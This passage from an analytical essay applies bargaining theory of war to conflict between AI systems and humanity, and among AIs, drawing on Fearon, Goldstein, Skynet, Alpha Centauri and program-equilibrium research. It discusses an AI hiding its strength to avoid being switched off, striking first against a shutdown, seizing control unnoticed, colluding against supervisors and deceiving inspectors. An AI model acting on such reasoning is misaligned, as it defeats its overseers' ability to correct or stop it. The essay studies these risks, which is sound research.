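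The AI would gain from correcting humanity's mistake, so Fearon asks what stops it from doing so. Truthfully claiming a 70 percent chance of winning does not help, because an AI with a 40 percent chance would make the same claim to get better terms. Proof might help, but giving it can weaken the AI, since engineers will close any networks it shows it has broken into.

Japan was in this position before its war with Russia in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence than Russia and knew how much its own army had improved. It repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia refused them because it was sure that such a weak opponent would not dare to attack. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the army, and Japan would have spoiled its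 war plan by explaining it to them.

A party can convince others of its strength by doing something a weaker party would not dare to do. States mobilize troops for this purpose, and an AI might shut down a city's electricity for an hour. Such a demonstration is convincing because it is dangerous, and it can start the war it was meant to prevent. An AI may also prefer to look weak, because a developer who knew its real strength might switch it off. In that case, humanity's estimate of 0.4 is a result of the AI hiding its strength.

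### When one side is growing stronger

Even if both sides agree about the odds of winning, they can still fight when those odds are about to change. Suppose there are two periods that count equally, and the prize is worth 1 in each. A war now decides who gets the prize in both periods. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now and will be 0.8 later, and war reduces humanity's payoff by 0.1.

| Humanity's choice | First period | Second period | Cost of war | Total |
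|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Wait | at most 1 | 0.1 | none | at most 1.1 |

To keep the peace in the first period, the most an AI can do is let humanity have everything. In the second period, humanity would get only 0.1 from fighting, so it would accept 0.1 and the AI can demand 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to humanity, which is less than it expects from attacking while it is still strong, so it attacks in the first period.

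Both sides would prefer giving humanity two-thirds of the prize in each period to fighting a war. Humanity would get 1.33 in total, slightly more than from war. The AI would get 0.67, while a war now would give it 0.6 minus its own costs. But in the second period, the AI could get 0.9 instead of 0.33 just by threatening to fight. Humanity can foresee this, so it does not believe the AI's promise to keep accepting one-third. This is a commitment problem, and it arises even though neither side is hiding anything.

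Making war somewhat more destructive for humanity doesn't remove its incentive to fight now. If humanity's losses from war rise from 0.1 to 0.2, fighting now becomes worth 1.2, but waiting falls to 1.0, because a stronger AI could use the threat of a more destructive war to demand more. In this example, waiting becomes the better choice only if those losses exceed 0.4.

Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. He cites German leaders in 1914, who worried that a stronger Russia would get its way in the Balkans even if it never invaded. He thinks this worry made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

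### Was Skynet right to attack?

The shutdown attempt in the second film fits the commitment problem fairly well. The operators make a preventive attack, trying to stop a system that is growing stronger while they still can. Once they try to shut it down, Skynet has to act immediately or not at all. An AI could also foresee a shutdown attempt and strike first.

The timing is less believable, because Skynet attacks less than four weeks after going online, when it is weaker than it will be at any later date. In the two-period example, the AI does best by waiting, since it can give up everything in the first period and still get 0.9 in the second, compared with less than 0.6 from an immediate war. A patient Skynet would have kept its operators calm, but in the films it has no chance to do so, because they notice at once that it has changed and try to shut it down.

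A large advantage from surprise can also lead to an open attack. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the AI wins with probability 0.85 if it strikes first and 0.55 if humanity does. With the earlier costs, the AI needs a share of at least 0.75 to refrain from attacking, but humanity will leave it at most 0.70, so no division keeps the peace. This happens whenever the gain in probability from striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs. Fearon thinks that so large an advantage is rare between states, and that even in July 1914 leaders did not reason this way. Surprise may matter more in computer attacks, where a defender who knows about a weakness can often repair it.

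### Goldstein's case for expecting war

Researchers applied Fearon's two causes to machines before anyone used them to examine a Terminator-like war at length. The research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes commitment problems as an important reason why cooperation fails even between well-informed parties.

 

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that better AI may not solve such problems by default, because they come from the parties' incentives, not a lack of ability.

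The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, makes the fullest argument about whether such a war could happen. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. They would not need a Skynet to command them. He imagines AI workers first going on strike, then pooling money, and later paying for their own police. A war could also begin as an uprising inside a weak state. He concludes, for three reasons, that the usual causes of peace might be missing.

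One problem is a lack of information about who would win. Governments can count an enemy's tanks and study its past wars, but nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, biological weapons would not harm software, and developers understand little of how their systems reach decisions. Goldstein recognizes that this shows only that the odds are hard to estimate, and that two sides can be equally unsure and still agree. He therefore adds that AIs and humans may analyse the same data differently, that both may bluff, and that people who think of AIs as docile tools may put their own chance of winning at 100 percent.

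That last point seems the strongest. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took an opponent's toughness as a sign that they were more likely to lose. If leaders are that slow to revise their estimates of other states, they could easily underrate an opponent they don't recognize as one.

Another reason is that AIs are likely to grow stronger, perhaps suddenly. Goldstein points to scaling laws (the regular improvement of language models as developers add data and computing power), to abilities that appear abruptly in larger models, and to AIs that improve other AIs. Sudden jumps matter most. Fearon argued in later work that rational parties may be able to keep the peace through a gradual shift in power by adjusting the terms of their agreement as they go. But Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring,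 which hides steady progress until a model gets a whole answer right.

Some deals would shift the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and so would humans who let an AI improve itself. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and Finland and the Soviet Union fought a bloody war.

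Goldstein's remaining reason concerns how a war might spread. He borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling the idea of a focal point, a solution that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. Enemies often stop at a river or a coastline, or avoid using nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to recognize the same limit. Goldstein represents the choice with these payoffs, in which the first number in each pair goes to humanity and the second to the AI:

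| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Humanity fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Limited war is best for both sides, but only if each expects the other to show restraint. With these numbers, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Shared limits give human enemies that confidence. But an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory for us to spare in return for it sparing ours, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

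This part of the argument is weaker for language models than for the alien minds of science fiction. Schelling's focal points come from shared culture, and the human writing these models learn from includes a good deal about the Geneva Conventions. The models can also talk with people, and Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states able to communicate would fail at a pure coordination problem of this kind. The lack of anything equivalent to hostages is harder to remedy, because a shared language does not give an AI a population it wants to protect.

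### Goldstein's remedies

Most of Goldstein's proposals follow from his diagnosis. Better tests of AI abilities, research into how models work, and war games would help the two sides agree about their odds of winning. Limits on how fast AIs improve would make power shifts smaller. He suggests creating focal points by giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or by publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of computers, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. He also wants more trade between humans and AIs, and a place for AIs in democratic institutions, because democracies have rarely fought one another.

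Some of these remedies would work against others. An AI state in Antarctica would give the two sides a clear border, but it would also give AIs a base from which to grow stronger, and he lists growing strength as a cause of war. He recommends designing AIs to reason as humans do, but also building many different kinds so that they have trouble acting together. The record of peace between democracies comes from human voters, so it may not apply to AIs that could copy themselves before an election.

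Goldstein gives no probability of war, and the model can't be used to estimate one. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war depends partly on chance. Fearon accepts that hidden information and the lack of an enforcer are always present in world politics, so they cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. Goldstein shows that the causes of war could be present between humans and AIs, but does not show that they would fight.

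Readers raised more basic objections when Goldstein posted his introduction online. One doubted that there would be a single human side and a single AI side. He replied that the argument needs only one AI, or a group acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Another reader compared AI disaster to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. If an AI cannot make or understand an offer, the bargaining model does not apply to it. The film does not apply either, because Skynet is an enemy with plans.

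### Why the war would probably be short

The film's war lasts 32 years, from 1997 to 2029, and the humans nearly win. A war like that requires the two sides to stay fairly evenly matched for decades. Suppose "fairly evenly" means that the AI has between half and twice humanity's strength. The AI would take 32 years to cross that range if its relative strength doubled every 16 years, but only two years if it doubled every year. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a long war is hard to reconcile with a machine that learns as fast as Skynet does in its first month.

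Fighting also reveals how strong each side is. If a war began because the two sides disagreed about their strength, each battle would give them a reason to revise their estimates, and eventually they should agree closely enough to make a deal. A commitment problem can keep a war going longer, since neither side trusts a truce. But it also gives each side a reason to defeat the other completely when it can.

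Goldstein leaves out AIs far stronger than humanity because strategic models of conflict don't apply to such cases, just as they don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills. The formula shows why. If the AI's chance of winning is 0.99 and its cost of war is 0.001, it will refuse any share below 0.989. Humanity would get less than nothing from fighting, so it would accept any terms. A peaceful deal still exists, but it leaves humanity with at most 1.1 percent of the prize, which is only slightly better than defeat.

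An AI much stronger than humanity would have little reason to build humanoid robots and hunt survivors through ruins. It could win quickly, or take control of companies, weapons and communications without people noticing when it became possible for them to lose. An AI much weaker than humanity would have good reason to avoid a fight. A long war is therefore most plausible between these extremes, and people disagree about how wide that range is. Goldstein calls it wide. One of his readers disagreed, and thought that most paths ended badly for humans whether or not the two sides were evenly matched for a time.

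The period when humans and AI are roughly equal could last longer than a doubling time suggests, because an AI may excel at some tasks while being unable to do others. A system that writes better software than any human team still needs people to repair transformers and build chip factories. As long as it does, it can't kill them without endangering its own supply of power and chips. This dependence makes a contest between rough equals more plausible, but it also makes war more harmful to the AI and gives it a reason to bargain.

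### Would a misaligned AI trade instead?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, thinks that AIs with goals unlike ours would be more likely to trade, compromise and build up wealth lawfully than to attack. Like Fearon, Barnett starts from the point that war is wasteful. An AI that wants something strange can usually buy it. People with incompatible religions trade every day, and each uses the proceeds for purposes the other thinks worthless. An online exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai partly inspired Goldstein's paper.

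The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry less about whether robots share their values than about whether both live under the same laws. Laws would protect AIs from one another as well as from humans. An AI that relied on those laws would have some reason to respect human property, since seizing it would show every other AI that property was not safe. AIs that earned and invested could come to own most of a much larger economy, but humans might still be richer than they are today.

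AIs and people could both gain from trade even if AIs were better at every task. A system that is a hundred times better than people at research and twice as good at plumbing gains by doing research and hiring a plumber. Economists call this comparative advantage. It guarantees that some exchange benefits both sides, but the plumber's wage may still be too low to live on. If running another copy of the AI costs less than the plumber's food and housing, the AI will not pay enough to cover them.

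*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines this kind of peace with a bargaining model. What humans receive depends on the AI's independence, its bargaining power, and how much a conflict would hurt them. An AI that no longer needs people loses less by giving them less. If it has no concern for humans and enough bargaining power, humans can fall below the model's baseline even while the AI still depends on them completely. As the AI becomes more capable, the terms change with each new agreement, and humans may not know how capable it has become, so both of Fearon's problems return while the two sides are still trading.

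Lawful wealth can also cause the power shift that makes agreements fragile. An AI that honestly earns enough to buy factories, data centres and a large share of the media is more likely to win a later conflict than it was when it was poor. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that trade depends on institutions, since without a trusted currency, credit cards and consumer protection, buyers and sellers would constantly fear being cheated. If AIs come to run the courts, police and banks that enforce the rules, human owners will depend on the AIs' goodwill. Fear of setting a precedent for seizing property may not protect people either, because AIs could agree that only human property can be seized. States have often protected their citizens' property while taking property from outsiders.

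*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in how the United States could reassure other countries if it gained a decisive advantage from AI. Even a promise backed by real sacrifices may fail to convince them, because the United States would gain so much by breaking it. Other countries may also believe that American intentions are good today but doubt that those intentions would last once the United States had overwhelming power. Humans would have both worries about an AI that promised to keep trading with them.

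Barnett's side has a good answer if the change is gradual. In the two-period example, humanity attacks because the AI's chance jumps from 0.3 to 0.8. If it rose only to 0.35, waiting could be worth up to 1.55, well above the 1.3 from fighting, and the AI could easily offer enough to keep the peace. A long series of such steps might never give either side a reason to start a war. But humans could still end up holding very little, so the lack of a war would not much reassure someone who fears that AI might push humanity aside.

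The commitment problem also applies to promises humans make to AIs. The law generally doesn't let an AI own property or sue over a broken contract, so a developer that promised to pay a model for its cooperation could keep the money, or retrain the model to stop asking for it. An AI that expects this has less reason to cooperate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AIs the right to hold property and make contracts, so that they have something to lose from a conflict. The proposal is most useful while humans still control the courts and AIs still need human customers, but it also lets AIs start accumulating wealth, and so power, then.

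## Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri: would advanced powers fight when they could sign binding treaties?

*Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri* is a 1999 strategy game set in the twenty-second century on a planet orbiting another star. Seven factions with different ideologies land there and compete for territory and technology. Their inventions transform the planet within about two hundred years, and the factions use these inventions to fight one another. Near the end, they approach a singularity, a burst of technological progress so fast that whoever starts it will have an outsized influence on everything afterwards. The factions then attack each other with antimatter bombs and even more destructive weapons to stop a rival from starting it first.

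A LessWrong post uses the game to show how readily people imagine future powers fighting as nations always have. It contrasts the game with dath ilan, a society in Yudkowsky's fiction whose people find war intellectually rather than morally puzzling. They can't see how intelligent parties could fail to notice that everyone would do better by signing an enforceable treaty and dividing the resources a war would use up or destroy. The post's author had associated the end of war with ideologies that promise peace after they win the final battle. Dath ilan suggested that parties with incompatible morals might stop fighting just because they had become better at bargaining, and that this might not take much more than average human intelligence.

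The post ends by warning readers not to model the future on the past or on familiar fiction. But dath ilan is fiction too, and its author chose to make it peaceful, just as the game's designers chose to include wars. Some readers of the post imagined dath ilan differently. One recalled a story in which its people begin hostile acts in another civilization's territory within minutes of first contact. Another predicted that its secret rulers would murder one another for control of the first superintelligence. None of this is evidence of how advanced powers would behave, so the argument has to depend on the bargaining model.

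The wars in *Alpha Centauri* owe a lot to its origins and rules. *Alpha Centauri* (2025), a history of the game, recounts that Brian Reynolds designed it after *Civilization II*, a game about historical nations. Hardcore Gaming 101's *Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri* praises the game for offering an alternative to brute force in a genre that usually started from war. But a strategy game normally has one winner. A treaty granting 40 percent of the planet could be useful to a real power, but it is worthless to a player who cares only about winning.

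### What a treaty saves

Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of computing power. The stronger one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy 30 units. The winner would take the remaining 70, so on average the stronger AI would get 0.6 × 70 = 42 units from a war and the weaker one 0.4 × 70 = 28.

| | Stronger AI | Weaker AI | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (on average) | 42 | 28 | 30 |
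| Treaty that follows the odds | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The treaty gives the stronger AI 18 units more than war and the weaker one 12 more. As in Fearon's model, both sides would prefer a range of treaties to war, here any that gives the stronger AI between 42 and 72 units.

Dath ilan's argument assumes that treaties are enforceable. In this example the treaty holds without enforcement as long as the odds stay roughly where they are. The stronger AI gains by breaking it only if its chance of winning rises above 60/70, or about 86 percent, and the weaker AI only if its chance rises above 40/70, or about 57 percent. If one of them might grow that much stronger, the treaty needs enforcement, which is the commitment problem again. An information problem could also prevent the treaty, because each AI has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

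States have few ways around either problem. AIs might have better ones because they are software. Clifton's post *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* discusses several of these as reasons for optimism. It is part of a series he wrote with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

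### Showing strength without giving it away

An AI could let a rival examine a copy of itself, which a human general cannot do. The rival could run the copy through thousands of simulated crises to see when it gives way, when it attacks, and whether it keeps its promises.

If AIs can prove how strong they are, that is sometimes enough to make them do it. Suppose they come in ten grades of strength, with ten the strongest, and each can prove its grade. Those in grade ten will do so to get better terms. Rivals can then infer that any AI that stays silent is below grade ten, so those in grade nine gain by proving their grade too. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade until only the weakest AIs have nothing to gain from proof. Economists call this unravelling. It fails if proving an advantage would destroy it, as when an AI's advantage is a flaw in its rival's software that the rival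 would repair if it knew.

One remedy is for each AI to send a copy of itself to a sealed computer. The copies inspect each other, work out who would win a war, and send back only what the originals need to reach a deal. A flaw in one AI's software affects the terms, but its rival never learns what the flaw is.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) propose conditional disclosure. An AI commits to reveal its strength and its secret if, and only if, its rival has committed to accept a division based on the true odds and not to exploit the secret. They prove that, under certain conditions, agents that can do this can reach outcomes that waste nothing, without a mediator.

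Agreeing to such a procedure can be difficult, though, because one side may expect to gain more by preparing for war than by accepting a fair arbitrator's ruling. One reader of the LessWrong post gave an example. Alice is sure to beat Bob in a war unless he has a secret weapon, which he has half the time. Even then she wins half the time, and if she first spends 3 units on searching for weaknesses, she always wins. The winner takes 20 units from the loser, but fighting destroys 2 of the winner's units and 10 of the loser's. If Bob always offers to let a trusted arbitrator inspect everything and order the average payment from a war without the search, Alice would receive 20 when he has no weapon and nothing when he has one, or 10 on average. By refusing, searching and fighting, she gets 20 − 2 − 3 = 15, so she refuses. The reader found 17 equilibria (combinations of strategies in which neither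 side gains by changing only its own), and all of them included war at least occasionally, though the reader acknowledged that other payoffs might allow lasting peace.

### Programs that read each other

Even when nothing is secret, two AIs may each be tempted to break a deal. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so players who can't bind themselves end up with 1 each. Two AIs deciding whether to honour a promise to disarm could be in the same position.

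Now suppose each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before choosing. A program can make a conditional commitment, a binding promise whose content depends on what the other party has bound itself to do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied such games in 2004 and defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by replacing its own.

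The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make the other defect against it. Two AIs from different developers would never have identical code.

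A sturdier program bases its move on what the other program will do. It can find this out by simulating its opponent, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a solution in which the program cooperates with a small probability, say 10 percent, without simulating anything, and otherwise simulates its opponent. When both programs use this method, the chain of simulations stops after about ten levels on average, when one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating. The program one level up cooperates in response, and so does each one above it, so the two real programs always cooperate. However, an opponent that always defects can exploit the program 10 percent of the time.

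*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this drawback by using mathematical proof. A version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system never proves anything false. The outcome is less obvious when two DupocBots meet, because each will cooperate only after proving that the other does.

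The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Both programs then find that proof and cooperate. The argument still works when proof length is limited, as long as the limit is high enough.

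Language models can now take part in games like these. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), models read 239 human-written strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, even when names that hinted at the strategies' behavior were removed. In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, reading their opponent's previous program before each new round. The copies instructed to deceive wrote programs that included feints and attempts at exploitation, but these programs did not score much better than their opponents.

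Newer models can probably read code better than these, but misreading one strategy in eight would be a serious problem for a disarmament treaty. A bigger limitation is that the short programs were transparent but the models that wrote them were not, and a model could replace a cooperative program with a hostile one in the next round. A treaty could bind an AI itself, rather than one of its scripts, only if the other side understood its neural network.

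AIs may not need full transparency to cooperate. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave programs only partial information about their opponents. In their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. But a treaty that saves two AIs 30 units may not benefit anyone else. The researchers study this kind of cooperation as a danger, because the AIs may be colluding against the people who are supposed to supervise them.

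### Merging goals

Two AIs could also remove the reason for fighting by combining what they want. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". The scenario forecast *AI 2027* imagines a treaty of roughly this kind between an American and a Chinese AI. The steps would be something like this:

1. The AIs negotiate how much each one's goal will count, taking into account how a war would have gone.
2. They design a successor that pursues the agreed combination.
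3. Each checks the design and watches the other's part of the construction.
4. Both transfer their computers, factories and weapons to the successor, and then shut down or follow its orders.

The two AIs' goals would have to be combined carefully. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and a unit of resources makes one of either. A successor that values each paperclip at 0.6 and each staple at 0.4 would make only paperclips. The staple-maker would get nothing and should prefer war. The two could instead specify a 60–40 split of resources, or have the successor maximize paperclips^0.6 × staples^0.4, which also yields 60 paperclips and 40 staples from 100 units. Less tidy goals would be harder to combine, and an AI trained as a neural network may not have its goals written down anywhere.

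The last step is also risky. An AI that hands over everything while its rival secretly keeps an army has surrendered. The two could transfer their resources in small stages, so that neither ever has much to gain from cheating, but a slower transfer leaves more time for something to change.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI might change its own goals without merging with anyone. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Once she has helped, it has no reason to give her the reward. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't help. If the AI could visibly rewrite itself to dislike breaking its word, Alice would help, and the AI would be better off even by its original goals. Miller and colleagues think this will usually require that the AI expects to do better by its present goals,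 cares how others will treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. An AI far stronger than everyone else would not care how others treat it, and could leave its goals alone.

Their paper opens with "A Motivating Fictional Story", in which a paperclip-maximizing AI makes a series of such changes. The argument about Alice works without the story, but the AI in it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to restore its old goals. Its programmers would have the same worry and even fewer ways to check, and an AI that can rewrite its goals to keep a promise can presumably rewrite them again afterwards.

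### How would anyone know the copy is real?

Copies, conditional promises and merged goals all require an AI to know what program its rival is running. An AI could hand over a peaceful program and keep its real one elsewhere. The rival would need proof that the program it inspected controls the weapons and that no other copy is stored offline. The published work on programs that read each other mostly assumes that this problem doesn't arise.

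A third party could help by running both AIs on its own computers and certifying what it runs, but both sides would have to trust it, and an AI powerful enough to start a war may be able to corrupt it. Inspecting a genuine copy of an AI could also mislead a rival, because the copy might work out that it was in a simulation and behave well until the simulation ended. And an AI that lets others examine its code gives them a chance to look for weaknesses.

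When readers asked about this, the reply on behalf of the series was that AGIs might find ways nobody can foresee to solve such practical problems, or equally to deceive each other. That seems fair, but it means the main case for optimism depends on an unknown.

Clifton argues that AIs may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors, in which case they would be little better than humans at avoiding war. Building a more transparent successor may also take time, during which a rival could gain an advantage. Much later, a civilization of AIs might be so complex that the only way to learn how willing it was to fight would be to run simulations that require enormous resources.

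Partial progress could make things worse. If AIs become better at binding themselves but not at revealing information, they may make and carry out more threats, because others will now take the threats seriously.

### When both sides commit first

Perfect honesty and unbreakable promises would still not guarantee peace. Suppose two equally strong AIs dispute 100 units, and war would again destroy 30, so war is worth 35 to each. Each AI can either bind itself to fight unless it gets 60, or wait. If only one binds itself, the other will accept 40, since this is better than 35. If both wait, they split the units equally. If both bind themselves, their demands add up to 120, so they go to war.

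| | B demands 60 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 35, 35 | 60, 40 |
| A waits | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If A thinks B will bind itself with probability q, demanding 60 is worth 35q + 60(1 − q) to A, and waiting is worth 40q + 50(1 − q). Demanding is better whenever q is below two-thirds. If each AI binds itself with a probability of exactly two-thirds, neither can do better by changing its plan, and they go to war 4/9 of the time (about 44 percent), even though neither has lied or hidden its strength and each would have kept any promise it made.

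The benefit goes to whichever AI commits before the other has decided, which creates what researchers call a commitment race. Each AI has a reason to bind itself while it still knows little about its rival, which is also when it is most likely to choose a demand that leads to war.

Conditional commitments don't automatically fix this. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting. One principal prefers slot 1, the other prefers slot 2, and both would rather meet at slot 3 than not at all. Each assistant expects the other to use a program that asks for its principal's favourite slot but gives in to an opponent that refuses to compromise. The best reply to such a program is to refuse to compromise, so both assistants do, and their principals don't meet.

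DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) sets out a model that helps explain why one AI might not simply wait and read the other's program. The model has two phases, separated by the moment when both AIs know which program the other has committed to. After that moment, the programs bargain. They either agree on a division or lock in incompatible demands, such as 50 percent for Alice and 70 percent for Bob. If the demands are incompatible, each program does what it had said it would do if talks failed.

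Most of the strategy comes before that moment. Each AI can bind itself to a complete program or only to some limits on it, for example never to accept less than half. It can open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. It can also prepare by thinking further or developing better ways to make its promises verifiable. A program might be quite opportunistic. One of DiGiovanni's examples demands everything if it can prove the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half.

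Suppose Bob can look up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own, which would protect him from a clash. Alice knows that anyone who looks first is probably planning to adapt, so she has a reason to write a program that demands more if Bob has looked. Bob may then prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of war. He may also avoid a program that lowers its demands whenever they clash with Alice's, since she could write her program to exploit that.

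DiGiovanni's model makes the strong assumptions that all commitments are fully credible, that there is no private information, and that only two AIs interact at a time. The first two rule out both of Fearon's main causes of war, yet the AIs can still end up fighting. The model doesn't assume that the AIs predict each other accurately or settle into an equilibrium, and DiGiovanni considers dropping that assumption one of the most important steps towards a good theory. Rational agents can reason in different ways, and an AI's past behaviour in small disputes may be little help in predicting what it will do in a very large one.

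The model doesn't give a probability of conflict. It also leaves out reputation, which could make conflict more or less likely. An AI that expects to deal with many others may keep its word to preserve their trust, or it may fight over something trivial to discourage them from making demands.

### Making a clash less costly

Even if AIs can't always avoid making incompatible demands, they might agree to settle them by something better than war. Two countries about to fight over a territory could draw lots instead, as Skynet and its operators might have done. Each side would have the same chance of getting the territory as if they had fought, and nobody would die. Researchers call such arrangements safe Pareto improvements, because they leave every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies the parties started with.

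DiGiovanni and colleagues describe what they call renegotiation programs. Each contains an ordinary bargaining program as its default. It checks whether the other side also renegotiates and works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same better outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise each runs its default. An AI that thinks its rival might be stubborn can therefore keep a tough default and still avoid a wasteful outcome if the rival also renegotiates and proposes the same alternative.

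Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, the paper proves that each will want to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee itself the lowest payoff it could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. No party ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands, according to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group where Clifton and DiGiovanni did much of this work. In the example with two demands of 60, each AI would get at least 40 instead of 35.

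The guarantee stops there because a more generous one would encourage tougher demands. If a clash always ended in an equal split, an AI could demand 60 and lose nothing when its rival did the same. Renegotiation with a guarantee of 40 prevents the destruction, but even this has some of the same effect in the simple table above, because demanding 60 would never be worse than waiting. Both AIs might then always demand 60, leaving each with 40 and wasting 20 units. The AIs that risked war two-thirds of the time got about 43 on average.

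The Center acknowledges that AIs may not adopt these arrangements. An AI, or the people supervising it, could lock in a commitment that rules them out before anyone has considered them. The 2024 result also assumes that each side can read the other's program precisely, and that nobody punishes a program merely for being willing to renegotiate.

### AIs that don't mind the cost

Avoiding the loss of 30 units matters only to an AI that would bear it. Suppose the war in the first example destroyed 30 units' worth of human cities and left the disputed computing power intact. The winner would take all 100 units, so war would be worth 60 to the stronger AI and 40 to the weaker one, the same as the treaty. Neither would have a reason to prefer the treaty. One reader of the LessWrong post remarked that human leaders have often been in a similar position, because the soldiers who will lose limbs don't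 take part in the negotiations.

An AI might also value harm to its rival. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely, but a milder form could result from training. If developers repeatedly select whichever AI scores highest relative to its competitors, they reward it for giving up some of its own score to reduce its competitors' scores by more. In the case of two equal AIs, war reduces each from 50 units to 35. An AI that cares only about its lead over the other has a lead of zero with or without war, so the destruction gives it no reason to avoid fighting.

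AIs might also be unforgiving, meaning they would rather punish a rival forever than accept terms they dislike. Two such AIs with different ideas of acceptable terms would behave as if they had locked in incompatible demands, even though neither had committed to anything. Clifton suggests looking for and removing training environments that produce such preferences, which developers could begin doing well before any AI could fight a war.

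### A contract before the race is over

The LessWrong post also proposes a way to avoid the game's final war. Total resources are about to grow enormously, so the factions could sign a contract in advance that gives everyone more of what they want, and nobody would need to race.

Growth makes agreement easier only for parties whose wants are limited. A faction that wants food, safety and a pleasant valley could be satisfied with a small part of a vast economy. A paperclip maximizer always has a use for more, so a larger prize gives it more to fight for. If the disputed resources grow from 100 units to 10,000 and war still destroys 30, a treaty saves only 0.3 percent of the total. The two AIs in the first example would then fail to agree if the weaker one put its chance of winning at 41 percent instead of 40.

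The timing of the contract matters too. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals are possible only while the parties share the same uncertainty about the future. Suppose two factions each have an even chance of winning the whole planet, and each assigns a value of 2 to the first half and 1 to the second. The gamble is worth 1.5 to each faction and a guaranteed half is worth 2, so both would sign an agreement to split the planet today. Once one of them knows it will win, it has no reason to sign. This is an argument against the common view that people should put off long-lasting agreements until they know much more.

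One reader of the LessWrong post asked what could enforce such a contract. Courts and armies from before the singularity would have no power over whoever came out ahead. The reader who predicted murder among dath ilan's rulers thought arbitration fails when the gap in power is large enough, unless the stronger party values obeying it for its own sake. So the leading faction would have to build the contract into the goals of its first superintelligence, and the other factions would have to verify those goals before the system became too powerful to correct. Nobody yet knows how to read an AI's goals reliably from its neural network.

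## The Spanish conquests as a precedent for AI takeover

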